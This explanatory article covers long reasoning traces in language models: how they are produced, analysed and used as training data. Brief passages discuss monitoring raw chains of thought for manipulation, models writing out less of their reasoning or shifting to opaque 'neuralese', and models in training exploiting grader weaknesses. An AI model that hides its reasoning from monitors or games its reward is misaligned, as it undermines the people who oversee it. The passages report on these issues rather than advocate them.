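# Long reasoning traces in AI models and their use as training data

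## What a reasoning trace is and how it became something to train on

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes to work through a problem before it gives a final answer. It can range from a few lines of arithmetic to tens of thousands of tokens of attempts, checks and corrections. Researchers also call it a chain of thought, and the companies that sell access to models mostly call it "thinking". A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released such a model, DeepSeek-R1, with traces that anyone could read and copy. Developers have since made traces standard training data for other models.

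### How language models learn

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It appends the token to the sequence and runs the model again. The model writes all its text this way, including reasoning traces.

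Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a token is drawn. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the chance of drawing it is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the first is drawn 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost every time near zero. Above zero, a model that runs many times on one problem will write many different traces, some ending in the right answer and some not. Much of the work on traces as training data depends on that variety.

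A base model has learned only to predict text, from a very large collection of web pages, books and code. It continues documents, and a question may get another question as its continuation. Developers then train it further in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning they give the model example texts, and it learns to predict them token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an example text $y$, the training lowers

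$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the total surprise of the model at each token of $y$, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The example text is the training target. In the plain version every token of it counts equally, whether it belongs to a decisive step or to the word "wait".

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. This requires no target text. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or probabilities of another, the teacher. With reasoning traces, this usually means supervised fine-tuning of the student on traces the teacher wrote.

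### The trace and the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model of that name, includes the template its developers used to train an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The template contains a short instruction to put the reasoning between "think" tags and the answer between "answer" tags, followed by the question. The model then writes the rest. The tags are only text, but a program can use them to separate the reasoning from the answer.

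Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to the company's Claude models, includes a small example in which the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The thinking block, which here holds a summary of the trace, names Euclid's algorithm and then shows three divisions: 1071 is 2 × 462 with 147 left over, 462 is 3 × 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly 7 × 21. So the answer is 21. A separate block then explains the method to the user from the start, in full sentences and under a heading. That explanation looks like working, but it is part of the answer, and the model wrote it for a reader after finding the result.

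Because the trace is separate from the answer, a grading program can check the answer and ignore the trace, and a chat application can hide the trace from the user. Software can also throw away old traces. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to the company's downloadable gpt-oss models, generally recommends dropping earlier reasoning once a final answer has followed it. But OpenAI's later hosted models, starting with GPT-5.6, by default receive any available reasoning from earlier turns.

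Writing steps down can help because each token passes through the same fixed stack of layers, so the model does roughly as much computation for a comma as for the answer to a hard problem. To write "21" at once, it would have to do all three divisions in a single pass. If it writes the steps, each pass has less to do, and every later pass can use the remainder 147 once it is in the text. A result from the top of the stack can re-enter at the bottom only as a written token, so a longer text allows a longer sequence of dependent steps. Anthropic similarly says that a model that answers in one pass has no scratch work to check and no chance to change its approach halfway.

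Models can also do some reasoning without writing it out, and the amount is growing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can manage tasks that would take a person about 18.7 minutes when it may output only a single token. The figure is uncertain because Astra had hit the ceiling on ten of the shorter benchmarks, so the analysis added ten invented ones, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that the model would fail them all. The upward trend is less doubtful. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that base models that predict text better also reason better without a written chain, and that some changes of architecture also improve this kind of reasoning.

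### From a prompting trick to a training material

The first traces were short, and people had to ask for them. Before the term "chain of thought" existed, Nye and colleagues had language models write out intermediate computations on what they called scratchpads, mostly for tasks about computer programs. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) treats this work as the forerunner of chain-of-thought prompting. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method that spread. Prompts at the time often contained a few example questions with their answers, and Wei and colleagues added a worked solution between each question and its answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution states that he started with 5 and that the two cans make 6 more, then gives the answer,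 11.

The method required no training, and the gains were large. With eight such examples in the prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It beat a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that used a second model to verify its answers. The ability appeared only in sufficiently large models. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that the examples soon proved unnecessary, since the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough to produce a chain of thought.

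The step from prompting to training came in the same year. *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, describes a loop in which a model sees a few examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for each of many problems. The rationales that end in the correct answer go into a training set. For each problem it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer and writes a rationale that leads to it, which also goes into the set. The model is then fine-tuned on the whole set, and the loop repeats. The first half of the loop is rejection sampling, which means generating several attempts and keeping only those that pass a check. It is still the basic filter for traces.

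*STaR* also reports two limitations. The starting model must already do better than chance, and GPT-2 was too weak to start improving even on arithmetic. The filter also lets through more bad reasoning when questions have few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a worthless rationale has an even chance of reaching the right answer and passing the check. The paper leaves the filtering of bad reasoning in such settings as an open problem. Any method that judges a trace by its final answer has the same problem, though a numerical answer is much harder to get right by luck.

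Modern long traces came from reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the first results to give the company confidence in the approach came in mid-2023, in a project called "RLSlow". In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced the resulting model, o1, which writes a long chain of thought before it responds. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question.

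OpenAI showed users a model-written summary instead of the traces themselves. The company hoped to monitor the raw text for signs of problems such as attempts to manipulate the user, and argued that this would work only if it did not train the model to make the text look acceptable. It also did not want to show users such unpolished text. Its other stated reason was competitive advantage, and hiding the traces made it hard for competitors to fine-tune models on them.

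DeepSeek-R1 removed that obstacle four months later. Its developers published the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough hardware could run it and read every token. The paper appeared in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* presents the work partly as a way to reduce dependence on human-written solutions, which are slow to collect and, in the developers' view, limit a model to human ways of solving problems. R1-Zero learned to write long traces from rewards for correct answers and correct format, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek also released several smaller models distilled from R1. Outside groups could now do what *STaR* had done, but with traces from a much stronger model.

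### Which models show their traces in late 2026

The leading models routinely write traces, and several no longer let users turn this off. Anthropic rejects requests to disable thinking on Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI rejects a reasoning effort of "none" on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's reasoning models produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

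Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI returns the raw reasoning text. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its newest models return no thinking text by default. A request to reproduce the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused. OpenAI doesn't return reasoning tokens through its API, the interface programs use to call the model, but it charges customers for them as output. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, describes a similar arrangement in which customers pay for the full thoughts but receive summaries.

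DeepSeek still shows its traces. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the V4 models return the chain of thought in a separate field from the answer. OpenAI also exposes the raw chain of thought for its open-weight gpt-oss models, but withholds it for the models it hosts. A developer can hardly hide the trace of an open-weight model, since whoever runs the model receives all of its output.

The hosted models may also be writing out less of their reasoning. OpenAI told Axios that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that the company had not intended this (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). The Information reported that part of Astra's performance came from a new technique that may have made its reasoning less transparent, which OpenAI disputes. *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) explains the worry behind such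 reports, which is that models could shift from English to "neuralese", a dense internal code that would be faster for the model and opaque to people.

### Benchmarks and scores

Four tests come up again and again in research on traces.

- AIME has fifteen problems to an exam and two exams a year, each problem with a whole number as its answer. One problem more or less moves a year's score by over three points.
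- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of high-school competition mathematics.
- GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level; most studies use its hardest part, GPQA Diamond.
- LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests over time, so that researchers can test a model on problems published after its training data.

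Most of the controlled experiments on traces date from 2025. Their scores are useful for comparing training methods but are a poor guide to what models can do now. In 2024, OpenAI already considered MATH too easy to tell leading models apart. Two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, whose problems are far harder than any on the AIME.

Researchers also count successes in different ways. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, usually averaged over many attempts to reduce noise. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. In majority voting, the model answers each problem several times and only its most frequent answer is graded. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems. On problem A it is right four times, and its six wrong answers are all different. On problem B it is right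 twice but gives the same wrong answer five times. Its pass@1 is 30%, its pass@10 is 100%, and its majority-vote score is 50%, because its most frequent answer is right on A and wrong on B.

| | Right attempts | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 4 of 10 | 40% | 67% | 100% | right |
| Problem B | 2 of 10 | 20% | 38% | 100% | wrong |
| Both together | 6 of 20 | 30% | 52% | 100% | 50% |

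The pass@2 figures are the share of all possible pairs of attempts that contain at least one right answer. For $n$ attempts with $c$ right ones, the general formula for pass@$k$ is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

Voting helps when a model's wrong answers differ from one another, as on problem A, and hurts when they agree. In practice it mostly helps. It raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 77.9% to 86.7%, and o1's from 74% to 83% with 64 attempts per problem. Pass@k instead measures whether the model can reach a correct solution at all, and someone with an answer key has to pick that solution out. Lucky guesses can easily inflate pass@k when answers are easy to guess. On questions with four options, blind guessing gives a pass@10 of 94%.

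## What is in a trace

### One trace, step by step

DeepSeek published a complete mathematics trace from R1's training data in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The company kept only traces with correct answers and threw out many that were hard to read, so this one is probably tidier than most raw output. The problem takes positive real numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that add up to 17 and defines $S_n$ as the smallest possible value of

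$$\sum_{k=1}^n \sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}.$$

For exactly one positive integer $n$, $S_n$ is a whole number, and the task is to find that $n$.

The model first restates the problem. It then notes that sums of square roots often relate to distances and tries a geometric picture. Each term of the sum is the length of the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs $a_k$ and $2k-1$. Placed end to end, the hypotenuses form a path that runs 17 units across and $n^2$ units up, because the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. The model writes that the path would be a single straight line if the segments somehow combined.

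The formula follows from that picture. The shortest path between the two end points is the straight line, which has length $\sqrt{n^4+17^2}$, and the path is straight if every $a_k$ is the same multiple of $2k-1$. So $S_n = \sqrt{n^4+289}$. But this argument never appears in the trace. Instead, there is an objection that the number of segments can't change, then a vague remark about scaling them. After the word "Alternatively", the model switches to Lagrange multipliers, a calculus method for finding the smallest value of a quantity under a constraint.

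The calculus takes longer. Setting each derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{a_k}{\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}} = \lambda,$$

with the same number $\lambda$ for every $k$, so each $a_k$ must be the same multiple of $2k-1$. Since they add up to 17, $a_k = 17(2k-1)/n^2$. The model puts this back into the sum and arrives at $\sqrt{n^4+289}$, which it could have read off the picture. Strictly, a zero derivative does not prove that the value is a minimum. The trace leaves that gap open, and the straight-line argument would have closed it.

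The model then begins a reflection with "Wait, that seems too simplified." It lists the steps it has taken, writes that they seem to check out, and continues with the same formula. This check had little chance of catching a mistake, since the model mostly repeats its earlier lines. Trying a small case would have tested more, such as $n=1$, where the only number is 17 and the sum is $\sqrt{1+17^2}$, which is what the formula gives.

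The model solves the rest quickly. If $S_n$ is a whole number $m$, then $(m-n^2)(m+n^2) = 289$. Since 289 is $17^2$, the two factors are either 1 and 289 or 17 and 17. Two factors of 17 would make $n$ zero, so the factors are 1 and 289, which gives $m = 145$, $n^2 = 144$ and $n = 12$. The model puts 12 back into the formula and confirms that $\sqrt{21025} = 145$. This check uses new arithmetic, so it would have exposed a mistake in the factoring, though not an error in the formula. The model then asks whether 12 is the only solution. It relies on the wording of the question, which specifies just one, although it had already ruled out every other case. The answer after the trace sets out the solution in order, without the doubts.

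Four sentences in the trace begin with "Wait", but only one starts a review of earlier steps. The others introduce the picture of the path, state that $17^2$ is 289, and factor a difference of squares. A student model fine-tuned on this trace learns to reproduce the unused idea and the empty check along with the steps that produce 12.

### Stages, behaviours and relations

Researchers have tried to describe such texts in general terms. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, read R1's traces by hand and found a consistent order of stages:

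- **Problem definition.** The model restates the task and usually ends with what it has to find.
- **Bloom cycle.** The model splits the problem into parts and works through them to a first candidate answer.
- **Reconstruction cycles.** The model reconsiders something from the bloom cycle, often after "Wait" or "Alternatively", and may reach a new candidate answer. There can be many of these cycles or none.
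- **Final decision.** The model writes that it is confident and commits to an answer.

They then had GPT-4o label 400 traces and inspected the labels manually. The traces came in equal numbers from mathematics problems, questions with a supplied passage that might be false or irrelevant, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests. The problem definition was about the same length in all four tasks, and most of the difference in trace length came from the reconstruction cycles. The bloom cycle was typically the longest. Later cycles tended to get shorter, though occasionally the model tried a new approach and produced a long one.

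Many of the short cycles return to a point the model has already settled, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. In one problem, R1 has to find how many bolts of fabric go into a robe that needs two blue bolts and half as many white ones. It gets 3, then goes back three more times to check what the "half" refers to, and gets 3 each time.

Another problem asks how many ways 8 people can sit around a round table if three of them want to sit together. R1 treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is correct. It then fixes one of the three, Pierre, in his seat, puts the other two on either side of him, and gets 240. In its 13th cycle it is still comparing the two results, and in its 20th it gets 480. The first two results differ because the 240 seatings are only those with Pierre in the middle. Any of the three can sit there, which gives 3 × 240 = 720.

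Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination in two ways. They counted the share of five-word sequences that recur in a trace, and they computed

$$H = \frac{-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)}{\log_2 N},$$

where $N$ is the number of words in the trace and $p(w)$ is the share of them that are the word $w$. $H$ is 1 if no word occurs twice, and it falls as the same words recur. On both measures R1 repeated itself more on harder mathematics problems. But longer texts repeat more phrases in any case, and harder problems lead to longer traces, so part of this result may simply reflect length.

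A different approach is to look for particular behaviors wherever they occur. Gandhi and colleagues chose four for their experiments on why some base models gain more than others from reinforcement learning. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, use the same four and define them as follows:

- Verification means explicitly checking the current result against the target.
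- Backtracking means recognizing that a path will not work and going back to try another.
- Subgoal setting means breaking the problem into smaller intermediate goals.
- Backward chaining means starting from the desired result and working back towards what the problem gives.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReasoningFlow* that stages are too coarse, because much of the checking happens within a few sentences. They split the trace into steps of a sentence or less and draw it as a graph, with arrows that always run from an earlier step to a later one. The sentence "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" contains a reasoning step and a planning step. The eight types of step are reasoning, planning, reflection, fact, restatement, assumption, example and conclusion. Fourteen types of arrow record how two steps are related. For example, the later step may follow from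 the earlier one, carry out a plan, start a check, express doubt or contradict what came before.

None of these groups labelled the $S_n$ trace, but their definitions would divide it roughly like this:

| Passage | Stage (Marjanović and colleagues) | Behavior (Gandhi and colleagues) | Steps and arrows (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | Problem definition | None | Restatement |
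| Pictures a path, then turns to calculus | Bloom cycle | Backtracking, though the model never finds that the picture fails | Reasoning, then planning with a "backtrack" arrow |
| "Wait, that seems too simplified" | Still the bloom cycle, as there is no candidate answer yet | None in the strict sense, as there is no target to compare with | Reflection, then planning with a "verify" arrow |
| Sets $S_n = m$ and factors 289 | Bloom cycle | Close to backward chaining | Reasoning |
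| Puts 12 back into the formula | Reconstruction cycle | Verification | Planning with a "verify" arrow, then reasoning |

The division into stages hides the checks in the middle of a trace, which are common. The reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied made 19.1 checks per trace on intermediate steps and 6.1 on the final answer. The graph also identifies false statements that the model makes deliberately. It contained 161 proofs by contradiction, in which the model assumes something in order to refute it, and 2,514 passages that worked through alternative cases one at a time. A grader that marks every false step as an error would penalize both.

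These counts depend on automatic labels. Two annotators separately labelled each of 31 traces and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 for the types of step and 0.92 for the arrows, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Google's Gemini models then labelled 1,260 more traces. Against the human labels, the models scored 0.87 out of 1 for the types of step but only 0.65 for the arrows, on a measure that penalizes both missed and spurious labels. The arrows scored 0.87 when the researchers corrected 30 of the automatic graphs by hand, but that score may be too high because people who edit existing labels tend to leave many of them in place.

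### How much models differ

Lee and colleagues also compared how often each combination of two steps and the arrow between them occurs. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, which do not write long traces, differed substantially (a divergence of 0.083, where 0 means identical). The reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B, which have the same origins as those two, were much closer, at 0.010. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B also resembled these two reasoning models. The frequencies varied more with the type of task than with the model.

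Marjanović and colleagues came to a different view of gpt-oss-120B. They found the same four stages in a Qwen3 model as in R1, but the gpt-oss traces were much shorter and had no reconstruction cycles. On one problem asking for the sum of three values of a function, Qwen3 computes the values, adds them, and then checks the sum and every value again, while the gpt-oss trace is a few lines of formulas. The two groups may have reached different findings because they used different problems. Marjanović and colleagues based this comparison on MATH-500, where a strong model has little to reconsider, while Lee and colleagues used a set of debating questions and two harder benchmarks, AIME and GPQA Diamond.

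Traces with a similar outline can still differ in ways that help identify which model wrote them. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) showed a language model pairs of traces from two reasoning models on the same question and had it describe the differences, with no categories fixed in advance. A simple classifier then used those descriptions to guess which model had written a new trace, and each wrong guess led to a search for further differences. Across 12 models, the classifier was right 80 to 100% of the time when the two models differed substantially in size, base model or specialty. Models with the same base were harder to tell apart.

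Small models repeated their reasoning more often, and one model specialized in code sometimes wrote Python functions to solve mathematics problems. Five smaller Qwen3 models were distilled from the 32-billion-parameter one, but training on its output evidently had not given them all of its habits. The classifier could tell the smallest from its teacher 80 to 93% of the time, and on science questions the smaller models more often repeated facts and switched between theories.

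### Traces as a debate among voices

Kim and colleagues read the same features as signs of a conversation. They argue that a reasoning model simulates several speakers with different personalities and expertise, who question and contradict one another, and that this is part of why it solves more problems. In one trace, R1 rewrites the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". It proposes wordings, then objects that one adds "deep-seated", which was not in the original. The judging model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified seven voices in this trace, including an inventive one and a critic who tries to preserve the original meaning.

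The study used 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. R1, QwQ-32B and four models without reasoning training answered them, and the judge counted conversational behaviors in each trace. R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to pose a question and answer it, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. The gaps between QwQ-32B and its counterpart were larger, at 46 and 38 points. These comparisons hold the problem and the length of the trace constant, so longer traces alone don't explain the gaps.

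To test whether this style helps, Kim and colleagues changed the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, and picked one that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then tested the model on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature while the model wrote raised its accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy only slightly, to 23.8%.

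This shows that the feature affects performance, but not that debate does, because the stronger setting also added almost six verifications per trace. In Countdown, the model can check any attempt with simple arithmetic, so more doubting and retrying should help whether or not different voices are involved. The study used a statistical model to attribute part of the gain to verification and similar behaviors, and a larger part to a direct effect, which could include anything the judge did not count.

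Kim and colleagues found further evidence when they used reinforcement learning to train a base model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Countdown. They rewarded only correct answers and correct format. The model's accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% in 250 steps, and questions and disagreements became more frequent, although they were not rewarded. By step 120 the model had begun to write "we" and remarks such as "Again no luck".

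The researchers also fine-tuned copies of the model before reinforcement learning, some on solutions written as dialogues and others on solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version reached about 38% and the monologue version 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the results were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. The Qwen model without this fine-tuning eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so for Qwen the dialogues mainly sped up learning.

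All the interventions used small models, and mostly one kind of puzzle. The voices are also hard to verify. The judge's weighted accuracy was 73% when it assigned words to speakers in transcripts of real debates, where its answers could be checked against the actual speakers. A trace has one author, so the voices the judge finds in it can't be checked this way. The definitions overlap with other schemes as well. For example, Kim and colleagues count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, but it is equally an ordinary check.

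R1's conversational tone may also come partly from its developers. Marjanović and colleagues point out that DeepSeek filtered R1's training data and had people correct some of it, so the model may not have discovered its human-like patterns on its own. For everyday tasks such as writing, DeepSeek explicitly asked for thinking in short paragraphs and a conversational tone. There is fairly good evidence that doubting and trying alternatives helps, but the claim that it helps because it is social goes well beyond that evidence.

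### Length and difficulty

Traces get longer as problems get harder. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes a test of R1 on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% and used 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on average. It used fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. DeepSeek defined difficulty by how often R1 itself succeeded. GPT-4o, which does not write long traces, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

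Newer models follow the same pattern. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, models' average token use rose roughly exponentially with task difficulty, across model families and thinking levels.

How hard a problem is for people predicts trace length less well. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), five reasoning models tended to write more on visual puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Irrelevant material can also lengthen a trace. Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 factual questions with a short passage. Its responses averaged 199 tokens when the passage was correct. When the passage was irrelevant, they averaged 1,311 tokens, even though R1 nearly always ended by declining to answer.

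Further training can make a model more accurate while weakening the link between trace length and difficulty. *m2sv* (2026) tests whether models can relate street-level photographs to maps. Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces on the examples that took people longer. Versions of Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned for the task became more accurate, but their traces were nearly constant in length.

### When longer traces do worse

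For a single problem, longer traces can be less likely to reach the correct answer. Marjanović and colleagues had R1 attempt each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems 50 times and grouped the traces by length. On several problems, and on average over all 30, accuracy rose with length and then fell. Qwen3 and gpt-oss showed the same pattern. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, lists several other studies with this result.

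Trace length affected accuracy mainly on problems of medium difficulty. When R1 multiplied numbers of up to 6 digits, it always succeeded, however much it wrote. With numbers of more than 12 digits, it almost always failed. Accuracy rose and then fell as traces got longer only at 7 to 11 digits. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports the same pattern for questions sorted by difficulty. Length had little effect on the easiest and hardest questions. On questions that a model solves some of the time, accuracy was highest when the trace was about as long as the model's average correct trace, or slightly shorter.

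The extra text may not cause the errors, since a model writes more when an attempt is going badly. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two explanations and illustrate each with a trace. In the first, the model starts on a wrong approach and keeps trying until it gives up. Stopping earlier would have helped only in the second, where the model finds the right answer, wrongly rejects it during a check and ends with a different one.

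Cutting traces short gives more direct evidence that much of R1's text on easy problems was unnecessary, though not harmful. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average. Marjanović and colleagues interrupted it at fixed token limits and made it answer immediately. They could remove nearly half the tokens without a substantial loss of accuracy.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) applies a similar test at many points within each trace, asking the model for an answer from its reasoning so far. For six models, including gpt-oss-20B and two Qwen3 models, between 41% and 74% of the thinking came after the point of highest accuracy. By the end of the trace, accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below that peak. The comparison is within the same trace, so a difference between easy and difficult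 attempts can't explain the drop. The size of the drop is less certain, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually a little too high. Most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged.

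## How reinforcement learning produces long traces

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning on example traces. The problems came from mathematics, programming and logic, where a program can check the results. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model received no reward for writing at length or for checking its work, but by the end of training it wrote long traces and checked its work often.

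### One step of training

At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each, at temperature 1 so that the attempts varied. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward with two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended only on the result. A mathematical answer had to match the known one, and a program had to pass a set of tests. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between "think" tags, but the content of that reasoning did not affect the score.

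The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, compares the attempts at a question with one another. If $G$ attempts earn the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

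Suppose the model makes four attempts, all in the right format, and only the first is correct. The accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The correct attempt is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.433. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The format reward adds the same amount to all four rewards, so it doesn't affect the advantages.

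| Correct attempts out of 4 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

A rare success is thus reinforced more strongly than a routine one. If only one of 16 attempts succeeded, it would have an advantage of 3.87.

The update then adjusts the model's weights to increase

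$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model in training writes attempt $o_i$ in response to question $q$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same probability for the version that wrote it. The two versions diverge because DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them across 16 updates. The ratio $\rho_i$ starts at 1. For a good attempt, the objective rises with $\rho_i$ until $\rho_i$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$, after which further increases bring no gain. For a bad attempt, the objective rises as $\rho_i$ falls, until $\rho_i$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$. This "clipping" limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model.

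The last term penalizes distance from a reference model:

$$D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1.$$

The KL penalty is zero when the model being trained and the reference model give the attempt the same probability, and positive otherwise. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over a long run.

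GRPO is a simpler relative of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partly written attempt. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, this prediction is especially hard for long traces because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a test on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO was therefore chosen mostly to save computing resources.

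### The same credit for every token

GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. If the correct attempt in the example contains a decisive substitution and a pointless "wait", both get an advantage of 1.73. If a wrong attempt contains a good check, the check gets −0.58, the same as the mistake.

Over many groups, much of this noise cancels out. A word that is equally common in right and wrong attempts becomes more likely about as often as it becomes less likely. In the long run, training reinforces whatever appears more often in right attempts than in wrong ones at the same question, whether it caused the success or merely accompanied it.

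When all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and only the slight pull towards the reference model remains. This happens with problems that are too easy or too hard. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 72% of its groups of 16 attempts will contain no success. Some later training recipes discard groups with identical rewards. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Apriel-Reasoner* that this filter removes more attempts from harder subjects, which shifts the mix of training data.

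Scoring each step separately would give more precise credit. DeepSeek tried this with a process reward model, which grades intermediate steps, but gave it up for three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is difficult, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling does not scale. Third, the model in training learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses, and retraining the grader takes extra resources and complicates training. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers.

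The company also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations of a partial solution and was used in the Go program AlphaGo. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the search again depended on a model that could judge unfinished work. Rewarding only the final answer avoided these difficulties, but the reward did not distinguish the steps that helped from those that didn't.

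### What changed during the run

The rise on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9% took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model improved most on hard problems. On the easier levels of the MATH collection, it soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it went from about 55% to 90%.

The traces grew steadily longer. DeepSeek also counted ten words that three people had chosen as signs of reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their total count rose five- to sevenfold over the run. Because the traces were also getting longer, this increase does not show that reflection took up a larger share of the text. "But" and "however" are also common in text that involves no reflection.

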